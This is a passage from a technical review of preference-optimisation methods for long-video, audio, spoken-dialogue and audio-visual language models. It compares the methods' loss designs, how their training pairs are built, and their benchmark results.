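| Video-MME, 17 minutes | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| LVBench, 68 minutes | 43.2 | 45.2 | 49.4 | 50.1 |

Huang and colleagues measure their gains against the original model's 512-frame scores, which gives a gain of 3.5 points on Video-MME. But the original model scored higher on that test with 64 frames than with 512, and the trained model beats that 64-frame score by only 0.4 points. So on Video-MME, the training mostly recovered what the model lost when it was given more frames than it was used to. On LVBench and LongVideoBench, the gain over the 64-frame score is more than six points. Stage 1 produced most of the improvement on every test in the table. The results have no error bars, so Stage 2's extra 0.2 to 1.2 points may be partly due to chance.

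### Scoring the time separately from the answer

If a model says that the man hides the key at 14:10 when he does it at 32:40, an ordinary preference loss treats the wrong time as a few wrong tokens. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models*, give the time its own probability. Their model first produces a special evidence token for each relevant event, and compares that token's vector with the vector of every frame. This gives each frame *t* a similarity *s_t* between 0 and 1. For an interval *I*, the probability is

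$$
g(I) = \prod_{t \in I} s_t \prod_{t \notin I} (1 - s_t)
$$

so a high value requires high similarity inside the interval and low similarity outside it. Factorized preference optimisation adds the logarithm of *g* for each interval to the usual log-probability of the text. It then trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected totals:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\big[\log p(y_w) + \textstyle\sum \log g(I_w)\big] - \big[\log p(y_l) + \textstyle\sum \log g(I_l)\big]\Big)
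$$

If five frames have similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the event is in frames 3 and 4, the correct interval has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.47. An interval shifted to frames 4 and 5 has a probability of about 0.006. If the text is equally likely in both responses, the loss is only 0.01. If all five similarities were 0.5, the two intervals would be equally likely and the loss would be 0.69. Frames that are in both intervals or in neither cancel out, so when a large shift in a closely sampled video changes many frames, the difference between the intervals' probabilities can far outweigh any difference between the texts' probabilities.

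Zeng and colleagues object to pairs like TPO's because a model given damaged input sometimes answers just as well. They instead start from correct responses and insert a known error. To create timing errors, they shift, add, delete or merge events. To create text errors, they use a language model to change a key fact or a program to repeat the description of the previous event. This makes it clear whether a pair is about finding the event or describing it.

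The preference step raised the average score for locating events from 39.5 to 42.3. When the model also had to describe the events, its locating score rose from 35.0 to 37.5, but the similarity of its descriptions to the correct ones rose only from 21.2 to 21.8. Without the separate evidence step and its related parts, the same locating score was 21.2, so most of the model's advantage came from its design rather than from preference training. These comparisons don't include plain DPO on the same pairs, so the benefit of scoring the time separately is unclear. There are also no results by video length. When an hour of video is sampled at 64 frames, the frames are about 56 seconds apart, and the method couldn't place an event more precisely than that.

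### Memory and computing time

A pair with 128 frames has about 33,000 visual tokens. Plain DPO runs both the model in training and the reference model on each answer, so it processes over 130,000 visual tokens for two answers that may be ten words long. The memory needed for training also grows with the length of the input, because intermediate results for every token have to be kept until the gradient is computed. The reference model needs no gradient, but its weights still take up 16 GB for eight billion parameters at two bytes each.

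Since the reference model never changes, a developer can run it once before training, store two scores per pair, and remove it from memory. The scores are valid only for the exact frames used to compute them, so training can't draw new frames on each pass through the data. Storing the scores always saves memory, but it saves computation only if training makes more than one pass. The software can also process the video once for both responses, because the video tokens come first and don't depend on the answer. With short answers, this would nearly halve the computation for the model being trained.

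LongVPO's anchor-only scoring further reduces the reference model's computation, because the model processes one clip instead of the whole sequence. Huang and colleagues report that training took about 70% as long as with full-length reference scoring and gave better results. Anchor-only scoring applies only to Stage 1, since a Stage 2 question can require scenes from anywhere in the video.

Training on fewer frames than the model will use later saves the most computation. Going from 512 frames to 128 cuts the visual tokens to a quarter, and the computation for attention, which grows with the square of their number, to about a sixteenth. LongVPO's main results come from training this way. Doubling the training frames to 256 in Stage 1 added between 0.2 and 1.3 points on the four long-video tests. For InternVideo2.5, a dedicated long-video model, going from 256 to 512 raised three of those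 scores by up to one point and lowered the LVBench score by 0.5. The extra frames seem hard to justify unless they are needed to show the evidence for the pairs.

Both methods use little compute by the standards of model training. Li and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs for about four hours, or 32 GPU-hours, with the vision encoder frozen. Huang and colleagues trained the whole model on 32 of the faster H100s for about ten hours. They split each long input across several GPUs to fit it into memory. They report that training takes about an hour without the splitting, but don't explain the tenfold difference. Neither paper reports peak memory, which often determines whether a smaller laboratory can run the method.

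### Finding the moment or seeing it better

A model can improve on long videos by finding the right moment more often, by understanding that moment better, or by handling very long inputs better. For example, before LongVPO training, InternVL2.5-8B stopped following the required answer format at around 1,000 frames, which would lower its score regardless of where in the video the evidence was.

Results by video length support different explanations for the gains. After LongVPO training, InternVL3-8B gained 4.8 points on the hour-long videos of LVBench and lost 0.4 on the 16-second clips of MVBench, so better perception of short clips is unlikely to explain the gain. On Video-MME, however, the same model's overall score rose by 2.4 points entirely because of the shorter videos, while its score on long videos stayed at 57.7%. TPO's gain on long videos was also small, which gives little reason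 to think that TPO mainly taught the model to search.

A developer could separate the explanations by using questions with known evidence times. The model would answer them before and after training, first from the key frames alone and then from the same key frames mixed with frames from the rest of the hour. Suppose the original model scores 60% with the key frames alone and 40% with the full set. If training raises the scores to 70% and 50%, the model has become better at understanding the moment. If the scores become 60% and 50%, it has become better at finding the moment or at coping with length. Replacing the other frames with blank ones would separate those two, since blank frames add length but nothing the model could mistake for evidence. Testing the model without the key frames would show how many correct answers are guesses.

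Huang and colleagues ran part of this test. They placed short clips among blank frames and found that existing models lost accuracy, especially when the clip was near the middle. After LongVPO training, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the blank frames. This is good evidence that the trained model handles long videos better, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can find the moment a man hides a key in an hour of footage of him in the same kitchen.

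The training also needs a control, such as a second copy of the model trained on the same questions and responses but with only the anchor clip as input. If this copy's scores on long videos rose as much as LongVPO's, the long training inputs would be unnecessary.

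## Building pairs for sound and speech

Suppose a phone in an office records a dog barking, a glass breaking and a woman saying "Great, another meeting." A model might need to name the sounds and their order, understand the words, or respond to how she said them. Each of these tasks needs a different preference pair.

| Task | Chosen response | Rejected response | Is the evidence in a transcript? |
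|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds and their order | The dog barks, then the glass breaks | The glass breaks, then the dog barks | No |
| Spoken words | She mentions a meeting | She mentions a meal | Yes |
| Manner of speaking (here, sarcastic) | "Sounds like you've had enough of them." | "Glad you're looking forward to it!" | No |

Pairs for spoken words are the easiest to make, because speech-recognition software can turn the recording into text and a text-only model can write or compare the responses. The remaining errors are mostly misheard words, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how to make pairs for such errors, either by putting mistakes into correct transcripts or by damaging the recordings.

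For the third task, a transcript can be misleading as well as incomplete. In one example from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), the speaker calls a party fantastic and asks to hear more about it, but their tone is mocking.

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a system can reply from a transcript alone. Each synthetic test sentence is spoken in two voices that call for different replies, and an automatic judge scores each reply from 1 to 5. A system that gives the same reply to both voices often gets 5 for one and 1 for the other, so an average near 3 suggests that it ignores the voice. A pipeline that transcribed the speech, wrote a reply and read it aloud averaged 3.02. Qwen2.5-Omni, which receives the audio itself, averaged only 3.25.

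When an audio model ignores tone of voice, the sound encoder is probably not the cause. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the vectors that four audio models pass to their language models. The classifiers could recover both intonation and emotion from three of the models, but they were weak on emotion for the fourth, Phi-4, when the wording stayed the same. If the tone of voice already reaches the language model, preference training can teach the model to use it.

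### Applying the three-part loss to sound

Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, tried to stop models from reporting sounds that are not in the recording. They kept the three terms of *mDPO*, with β at 0.2, but replaced its cropped picture with a distorted recording. They trained only Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, adjusting a small set of added weights.

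For multiple-choice questions, the rejected response is a wrong option picked at random. This takes no extra work, but a random option, such as "a trumpet" for the office recording, may be one the model is already unlikely to choose. The wrong option to which the model assigns the highest probability would make a harder pair. For yes-or-no questions, the rejected response can only be the other word.

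The first test uses questions from the DCASE 2025 challenge, some about the timing of sounds and others requiring more complex reasoning. The second, AH Existence, has 10,800 clips that each mix three sounds over a background, with questions about whether a particular sound occurs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Distortion used in training | DCASE, all questions | DCASE, timing only | AH Existence |
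|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.0 | 39.2 | 55.6 |
| Complete silence | 66.7 | 43.1 | 81.3 |
| Whole recording reversed | 67.1 | 44.1 | 83.0 |
| Random noise | 67.4 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| Short stretches silenced | 66.6 | 39.5 | – |
| Some frequency bands removed | 67.3 | 43.4 | 79.2 |
| Reversal, noise and missing bands | 70.0 | 43.8 | – |

Models trained with any one of the five distortions score within 0.8 points of one another on DCASE. The model trained with silence scored 71.4% on the validation questions and 66.7% on the test questions, so chance could easily explain the differences between distortions. Combining three distortions added 2.6 points, but it also tripled the number of training examples.

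The input term, the only part of the loss that uses the distorted recording, contributed little. Leaving it out lowered the score on the validation questions from 71.4% to 68.9%, still 12.9 points above the untrained model. Leaving out the response term gave 70.4%, and leaving out the anchor gave 64.0%. Since the anchor simply makes the right answer more likely, supervised fine-tuning on the same answers might produce much of the improvement, but Cosgrove and colleagues didn't test this. The figures may also contain an error, because the untrained model has exactly the same three DCASE scores on the validation and test questions, which is unlikely for two different sets.

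Contrastive decoding, which needs no training, scored 76.7% on AH Existence with the same model. It compares the model's predictions for the true and degraded recordings and favours answers that depend on the true one. Preference training beat it by up to 6.3 points. Part of the gain could come from correcting a tendency to answer "yes" too often, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

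The evidence for better temporal reasoning is weaker. Accuracy on timing questions rose by at most 4.9 points, to 44.1%, while two leading teams in the challenge scored 60.4% and 62.6% using extra training data.

### Which distortions remove the evidence

Cosgrove and colleagues applied each distortion to every question, whatever the question was about. The effects on the office recording would be roughly as follows.

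| Distortion | Is there a dog? | Which came first, the bark or the glass? | What did the woman say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete silence | Evidence gone | Evidence gone | Evidence gone |
| Reversal | Bark usually recognisable | Answer changes | Words unintelligible |
| Faint noise | Still audible | Still audible | Still audible |
| Short gaps or missing bands | Usually audible | Usually audible | Mostly audible |

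Their best noise setting had a standard deviation of 0.02 relative to the waveform's amplitude. If that means 2% of the signal's own level, the noise is about 34 decibels quieter than the signal, a faint hiss. The input term then teaches the model that "yes, there is a dog" is a worse answer when the recording has a slight hiss. Ding and colleagues found the same kind of false rejection with shuffled video.

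Reversal works better here for questions about order than it did with the door video, where a closing door played backwards looked like an opening one. A bark played backwards doesn't sound like breaking glass, so reversing the office recording swaps the order of the two sounds. Reversal is much less useful for the question of whether there is a dog.

All five distortions also produce false pairs when the correct answer is "no". If a recording contains no cat, "no" is still the correct answer to "Is there a cat?" when the recording is silent, reversed or noisy, but the input term lowers the probability of "no" anyway.

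Editing individual sounds would work better. A program mixed the AH clips from separate recordings, so it could remove the dog, add a cat, or swap two sounds while still playing each one forwards. Each new clip would have its own correct answer, as with the edited photographs in the two-way loss.

### A pair whose answer depends on the voice

To teach a model to listen for tone, a developer can record "Great, another meeting" twice, once sincerely and once sarcastically, and pair both recordings with the same two replies.

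| Recording | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | "Glad you're looking forward to it!" | "Sounds like you've had enough of them." |
| Sarcastic | "Sounds like you've had enough of them." | "Glad you're looking forward to it!" |

With either row alone, the model could learn a shortcut based only on the words. If it trained on just the sarcastic recording, for example, it could learn to be sympathetic whenever someone mentions a meeting. With both rows, a preference based only on the words helps on one pair and hurts at least as much on the other.

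Let *d* be the margin by which training has come to favour the sympathetic reply. If training ignores the voice, *d* is the same for both recordings and the average loss is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)\big]
$$

The average loss is lowest at *d* = 0, where it equals 0.69, the loss before training. If *d* is 2 for both recordings, the sarcastic pair has a loss of 0.13 and the sincere pair 2.13, for an average of 1.13. The model can reduce both losses to 0.13 only if *d* is 2 for the sarcastic recording and −2 for the sincere one, which requires it to tell the recordings apart.

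The model could still distinguish the recordings by something other than tone. If one actor or speech synthesiser produces all the sarcastic sentences, the model may learn to recognise that voice. The same speakers and equipment should therefore appear equally often in both roles. The sentence must also be plausible in both tones, and listeners should agree about which tone they hear.

### Datasets with contrasting voices

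Yang and colleagues used a language model to write neutral sentences, such as "I just bumped into my ex", and two contrasting ways of saying each. They discarded sentences whose wording revealed the speaker's state or where the voice would not change the reply, then synthesised the speech. The contrasts cover emotion, sarcasm, age and gender.

They first fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, on demonstrations, and then used GRPO with a reward model that scored its spoken replies, instead of fixed preference pairs. On the synthetic test sentences, the average score rose from 2.89 to 4.08 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.44 after GRPO. For sarcasm, the scores were 2.67, 4.29 and 4.54. Demonstrations produced most of the improvement, but GRPO reduced the number needed. Fine-tuning on 20 hours of demonstrations followed by GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning alone on all 100 hours. With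 five hours, GRPO didn't help, because the model produced too few good replies for the reward model to learn from.

The reward model was trained using a model closely related to the test's judge, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Whether model judges can detect tone at all is a separate question. Yang and colleagues report that a human evaluation supports their findings.

Some of the contrasts involve manners as well as accuracy. When a child's voice asks how to buy stock, the example reply usefully mentions a parent or guardian. When someone asks for help choosing gym clothes, the reply depends on whether the voice sounds male or female. Many people might not want an assistant to guess their gender from their voice, so a developer who uses such a pair is deciding that the guess is acceptable.

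Two other collections have suitable recordings but were made for analysis. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) uses ambiguous sentences that actors spoke in two contrasting emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a reply for each emotion. The dataset is for auditing judges, but a developer could turn each item into two preference pairs by making each reply the chosen response for one recording and the rejected response for the other. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) uses the Expresso dataset to compare recordings of the same speaker saying the same words in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered. These pairs control for the speaker's identity, but a developer would still need to add replies.

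Datasets that teach a model to follow a style request, such as "sound cheerful", serve a different purpose. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that a model's success at such requests is weak evidence that it can choose a suitable style when the user hasn't named one.

### When the answer is spoken

A model that answers in speech produces audio tokens as well as text. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a 130-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun that alternates ten text tokens with fifteen audio tokens. Its developers found that DPO over all tokens left the text and the voice misaligned, so they removed the audio tokens from the loss. With *A* as the set of audio tokens, the masked loss is

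$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t:\,y_{w,t} \notin A} r_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t:\,y_{l,t} \notin A} r_t(y_l)\Big), \qquad r_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})}
$$

This is the DPO loss with the sums restricted to text tokens. The model uses about 42 audio tokens per second of speech, so a ten-second answer has over 400, compared with perhaps 35 text tokens. If a judge preferred the answer for its words, most of the full sum comes from tokens that had little to do with the decision. Suppose the text log-ratios are +1 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, while the audio log-ratios are −6 and +4. With β at 0.1, the margin over all tokens is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17, so training strongly adjusts the audio token probabilities. The margin over text tokens alone is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60.

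The masked loss can do little to teach a better tone of voice. If two answers have the same words but one sounds warm and the other flat, their text tokens are identical, and the loss can distinguish them only through the effect of earlier audio tokens on later text. Training on the text can still change the voice, because the same weights produce both text and audio tokens.

The Step-Audio developers give no figures comparing masked and unmasked training. Their final model is a weighted average of three versions, and the DPO version has a weight of only one eleventh, so the model's test results are weak evidence of DPO's effect. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares masked and unmasked training on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) does so on Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the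 same time.

| Model and test | Before training | DPO on all tokens | DPO on text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio, knowledge and reasoning | 55.0% | 35.1% | 54.4% |
| VITA-Audio, speaking style | 2.55 | 1.22 | 2.56 |
| Kimi-Audio, knowledge and reasoning | 69.1% | 61.8% | – |
| Kimi-Audio, speaking style | 2.56 | 1.70 | – |
| Moshi, spoken questions | 36.1% | 35.5% | 39.2% |
| Moshi, safety | 70.9% | 69.7% | 77.8% |

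DPO on all tokens lowered every score. Restricting DPO to text tokens avoided most of the drop on VITA-Audio but didn't improve these two scores, and refusal of harmful requests on another test fell from 94.1% to 71.3%. Moshi improved on both its tests, so restricting DPO to text seems to help only if the pairs are good.

Chen and colleagues also found that automatic judges agreed with people less about how an answer sounded than about what it said. They therefore applied GRPO to only the text tokens and supervised fine-tuning to all the tokens. The supervised part always made up at least a fifth of the loss. This raised VITA-Audio's two scores to 57.6% and 2.91. GRPO on all tokens, without supervised fine-tuning, scored 55.4% and 2.43, so training on audio tokens doesn't always do as much damage as it did with DPO.

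Preference training on the voice itself is possible if the words stay fixed. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, used a model that writes its reply before speaking it, so the log-probability of an answer has two parts:

$$
\log \pi(\text{answer}) \approx \log \pi(\text{text}) + \log \pi(\text{speech} \mid \text{text})
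$$

For pairs about meaning, they trained only the first part, which worked better than training both parts. For pairs about the voice, both answers had the same text, and they trained only the second part. The chosen recording was more natural, easier to transcribe, or closer in emotion to a human speaker's reply. They report that training on all the kinds of pair together improved both meaning and naturalness. The voice pairs don't teach the model to detect a user's sarcasm, because they compare only how the answers sound.

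*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses pairs that favour the wording of natural spoken Japanese over a written style. This is one of the few cases in which the preferred response is better for reasons other than accuracy.

### Timing and interruption

If a user says "I'd like to cancel", pauses for a second, and adds "the Tuesday booking", a model that replies during the pause has interrupted, even if its words are sensible. Wu and colleagues used real conversations with Moshi to build preference pairs for timing errors. The chosen response started after the user finished if the model had interrupted, and was a timely answer if the model had stayed silent for too long.

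The preference loss for Moshi could teach timing while ignoring the audio tokens, because Moshi's text is aligned with time. The model produces either part of a word or a padding token every 80 milliseconds, so a one-second delay appears as about twelve extra padding tokens. In other models, a mask like Step-Audio's might remove timing information along with the voice.

Training Moshi only on pairs from cases of excessive silence raised its accuracy on spoken questions from 36.1% to 39.4%, but the number of words it spoke before a long pause rose from 21 to 89. Wu and colleagues settled on a mixture with fewer such pairs, which gave 39.2% accuracy and 51 words before a long pause. Human raters scored the trained model higher on all three measures in conversations of about 30 seconds, but the results were mixed in longer ones.

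Later work found a similar conflict between replying quickly and waiting through pauses. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that adding fast-paced conversations to supervised training made the model reply sooner but handle pauses worse. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that open models without specific training on pauses handled them very badly. Reinforcement learning may help with both. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained this way took and yielded turns more reliably than one with only supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of dialogue.

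Timing scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), the same Moshi recordings scored 42.3% for turn-taking under one scoring method and 95.0% under another. Adding five seconds of silence before the user spoke raised the lower score to 88.8%, probably because Moshi tends to open with a greeting that otherwise overlaps with the user's first words.

### How much data there is

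There are more preference pairs for spoken dialogue than in most of the image and video projects described above. MIA-DPO used 28,900 multi-image pairs, and the largest video set had 125,000. Far fewer pairs exist for naming sounds and responding to tone.

| Skill | Training data | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Naming sounds and their order | About 9,700 DCASE questions and 10,800 AH clips, including those kept for testing (Cosgrove and colleagues) | One |
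| Responding to tone | 10,000 demonstrations and up to 100,000 spoken prompts (Yang and colleagues) | One |
| Content and timing of replies | 154,301 pairs with separate contexts (Wu and colleagues) | Two versions of Moshi |
| Content and sound of replies | 165,700 pairs, of which 21,600 concern emotion (Arora and colleagues) | Two related designs |

The two large sets can't fill the gap. Wu and colleagues deleted their users' audio for privacy and had a synthesiser read the transcripts with the original timing, which removed most of the tone. Arora and colleagues used real telephone conversations, but their emotion pairs concern how the model sounds rather than how it responds to the caller's voice.

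Four projects with different models provide evidence for keeping audio tokens out of preferences about content. There is much less evidence for input pairs with distorted sound. It comes from one 7B model, and the only test of the input term itself found a difference of 2.5 points on validation questions.

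## Building pairs for video with sound

If a video of a barking dog is muted, a model asked to describe the sound may still answer "a dog barking", because the picture shows the usual source of that sound. The opposite error also occurs, when a dog barks off screen and the model describes a dog in the picture. Papers call these errors cross-modal or cross-channel hallucinations. Ordinary videos do little to correct them, because a barking dog on screen nearly always comes with a bark, so a model that guesses the sound from the picture is usually right.

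*Beyond Text-Dominance* found that most models rely more on the picture when the channels conflict. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) measured the effect on Video-LLaMA2, an open model. Giving it more frames lowered its accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%, while adding the soundtrack raised its accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5% to 77.2%.

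### Which answer should win

To separate the video and audio channels, a developer can keep, remove or swap each one. The examples in the table start from a clip of a dog barking in a garden, with its original sound.

| Picture | Sound | Question | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | What do you hear? | A dog barking | Nothing |
| Kept | Removed | What do you hear? | Nothing | A dog barking |
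| Kept | Swapped for a violin | What do you hear? | A violin | A dog barking |
| Kept | Removed | What animal do you see? | A dog | There is no animal |
| Removed | Kept | What do you see? | A black screen | A dog |
| Swapped for an empty street | Kept | Do you see a dog? | No | Yes |
| Swapped for an empty street | Kept | Is there a dog nearby? | Probably, because one is barking | No, the street is empty |
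| Kept | Swapped for a violin | Do the sound and picture match? | No | Yes |
| Swapped for two dogs, each opening its mouth at different times | Barks in time with the left dog | Which dog is barking? | The left one | The right one |

The first row stops the model from learning to deny every sound, and the fourth stops it from rejecting what the picture shows whenever the sound is missing. The question about a dog nearby doesn't specify a channel, so evidence from either one counts. Only the last two questions need evidence from both channels.

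### Two tests with yes-or-no questions

AVHBench has about 5,000 questions on 2,000 videos. Its main questions ask whether something is visible or audible when the other channel may be misleading. CMM ("Curse of Multi-Modalities") has 2,400 questions on 1,200 videos and pairs each question about something present with one about something absent. It reports accuracy separately for each kind, because a model that always answers "yes" would be right on every question about something present.

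That bias is common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *OMNIDPO* that Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to 81% of AVHBench's questions about sound. Its precision and recall imply that it recognised 99% of the sounds that were present but also claimed to hear 64% of those that were absent.

### An input term for each channel

Chen and colleagues' method, OmniDPO, starts with web videos that have a soundtrack. Qwen2-Audio, which takes no visual input, describes the sound. Qwen2.5-VL, which takes no audio, then answers a question about the video twice, once with that description and once without it. The first answer is the chosen response and the second is the rejected one. For the garden clip with its sound, the chosen response might be "The dog is barking at a van" and the rejected one "The dog is watching a van". The process produced 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos.

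These pairs rarely cover cases like the muted dog, where the sound doesn't match the picture. Chen and colleagues discarded videos without a soundtrack, and in the rest, the sound usually fits the picture. If Qwen2.5-VL's response describes a dog as barking based on the picture alone, it is probably right, so the two responses in the pair differ little.

The loss adds two input terms to plain DPO, one for each channel. With *v* as the picture, *a* as the sound, and *v′* and *a′* as noisy copies, it is

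$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(h(v,a,y_w) - h(v,a,y_l)\big) - \lambda_V \log \sigma\big(h(v,a,y_w) - h(v',a,y_w)\big) - \lambda_A \log \sigma\big(h(v,a,y_w) - h(v,a',y_w)\big)
$$

where *h* is the scaled log-ratio and both weights λ are 1. With two input terms, the loss takes twice as many model runs as plain DPO. It has no anchor.

Suppose "A dog is barking" has a log-ratio of +5 with the true clip, +1 with the noisy picture and +5 with the noisy sound. With β at 0.1, the picture term is 0.51 and the sound term is still 0.69, as it was before training. The model has learned the response from the picture alone. A developer who records only the sum of the two terms would miss this.

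OmniDPO applies both terms to every pair, whatever the question, so it can produce the same false rejections as shuffled video. For a question about the dog's colour, the sound term makes "brown" less likely when the soundtrack is noisy. Chen and colleagues argue that a model with less information should be less sure, which is reasonable for a question about the whole clip but not for one about colour. The paper also describes the altered sound as noisy in one place and muted in another, so it is unclear how much of the sound remains.

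On Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniDPO raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions from 67.6% to 77.5% and on picture questions from 74.1% to 84.4%. Plain DPO on the response pairs scored 68.7% and 71.7%, so the input terms produced nearly all of the gain. The input terms mattered less on CMM, where accuracy on questions about absent things rose from 70.2% to 73.3% with plain DPO and to 74.7% with OmniDPO. On a second model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, OmniDPO beat plain DPO by at most two points on both kinds of AVHBench question.

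Training with only one channel's term could harm the other channel. With only the picture term, accuracy on picture questions rose to 82.4%, but accuracy on CMM's audio-language questions about absent things fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. With only the sound term, accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions reached 76.7%, nearly as high as with both terms.

### Swapping the soundtrack

Baid and colleagues object that a noisy soundtrack still broadly fits the picture, so it doesn't create the conflict that causes the error. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO), replaces the soundtrack with one from another clip. They took 5,000 captioned clips and had GPT-5 split each caption into what is visible and what is audible. They then built two kinds of pair, shown here with the dog's bark swapped for a violin:

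- A response pair, which they call an attribution pair. The input is the dog with the violin, and the prompt is "Describe what you hear." The chosen response is "A violin is playing" and the rejected one is "A brown dog is standing on the grass."
- An input pair, which they call a sensitivity pair. The response is "A brown dog is barking on the grass", and training makes it more likely with the original sound than with the violin.

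In the attribution pair, the picture gives no clue to the violin, but the wording hints at which response is chosen, because the chosen response always describes a sound and the rejected one never does. The rejected response also isn't the error that the method targets. "A dog is barking" would be a harder rejected response, and the developer already has it as the audible half of the original caption. Still, attribution pairs without a swapped soundtrack worked worst in Baid and colleagues' comparison, so the model was learning more than a style of response.

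They trained only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model, which took about three hours on one GPU. Only 60% of the pairs were of these two kinds, and the rest were OmniDPO's noise and response pairs, so the results are for a mixture. The table gives results for Video-LLaMA2. The CMM columns are for questions where the picture may mislead the model about the sound. The last column gives CIDEr scores, which measure word overlap, for descriptions of swapped soundtracks.

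| Training | AVHBench, sound | CMM, present | CMM, absent | Descriptions of swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 82.0% | 64.5% | 13.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.2% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 16.9 |
| Plain DPO | 76.0% | 82.5% | 72.0% | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 79.9% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 30.6 |

ACPO's lead over OmniDPO is small on AVHBench and much larger on the descriptions. The description test closely resembles the attribution pairs, so training on a similar task may explain part of the lead there. The CMM result is more convincing because ACPO greatly reduced invented sounds compared with the untrained model, while missing only slightly more real ones.

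Supervised fine-tuning on captions for the clips with swapped soundtracks did not improve accuracy on sound questions, which stayed at 74.0%, and it lowered accuracy on picture questions from 77.2% to 64.3%. ACPO also raised accuracy on sound questions for two other models, from 63.2% to 68.8% for video-SALMONN-2 and from 66.7% to 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Models trained with ACPO still missed brief, quiet sounds, such as the clink of a coin under speech.

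### Treating the relevant channel differently

Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, address the problem of the brown dog and the noisy soundtrack. They label each question as being about the picture or the sound. The model's output should change when noise covers the relevant channel, and stay the same when noise covers the other one. For a question about sound, let Δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is

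$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\tau\,\Delta(v,a) - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}(v,a) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\,\Delta(v',a) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\,\Delta(v,a')\big)
$$

For a question about the picture, the two channels swap roles. The software treats the values for the altered inputs as constants, so training never directly lowers a response's probability under an altered input. Those values do change how strongly each pair updates the model. If the model already prefers the right answer with the sound obscured, the last term is large and the loss is low, so the update is weak. If it prefers the wrong answer, the update is strong.

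(The paper sets τ to β + β_inv + β_sens, but the objective from which it derives the loss implies a minus sign before β_sens. Anyone implementing the method should check this.)

The term for the irrelevant channel has to stay weak because that channel can hold useful evidence, such as a bark that helps confirm a blurred shape is a dog. Chaubey and colleagues set β_inv to 0.02 and β_sens to 0.05, and results worsened with a higher β_inv. The MoD-DPO++ version adds a penalty that discourages answers the model would give from the question alone.

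Their 18,112 pairs include both original and swapped soundtracks, and the rejected response contains details from the wrong channel. For the muted dog, the rejected response would be "A dog is barking", which ACPO's pairs lack. Replacing these responses with irrelevant ones lowered the AVHBench average from 80.4% to 77.9%. Using only original soundtracks lowered it to 76.7%, and using only swapped ones lowered it to 78.2%. With light noise on the altered inputs, the average was 72.7%, barely above the untrained model's 72.1%, which supports the objection to alterations that leave the evidence intact.

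All three studies tested OmniDPO on AVHBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is for ACPO or MoD-DPO++.

| Study and model | Questions about | Before training | Plain DPO | OmniDPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | Sound | 67.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | – |
| | Picture | 74.1 | 71.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Baid and colleagues, Video-LLaMA2 | Sound | 74.0 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
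| | Picture | 77.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Chaubey and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | Sound | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| | Picture | 84.2 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 88.2 |

Before preference training, Chaubey and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Omni scores almost the same as Chen and colleagues' model does after OmniDPO, so differences in prompting or scoring may matter as much as the training. OmniDPO's gain on sound questions is 9.9 points in its own paper but only 4.4 and 3.4 in the other two. Baid and colleagues trained only the audio connector, which may have limited the gain from a method designed to train the whole model. MoD-DPO++ and ACPO have not been compared on the same model and data, so they cannot be ranked.

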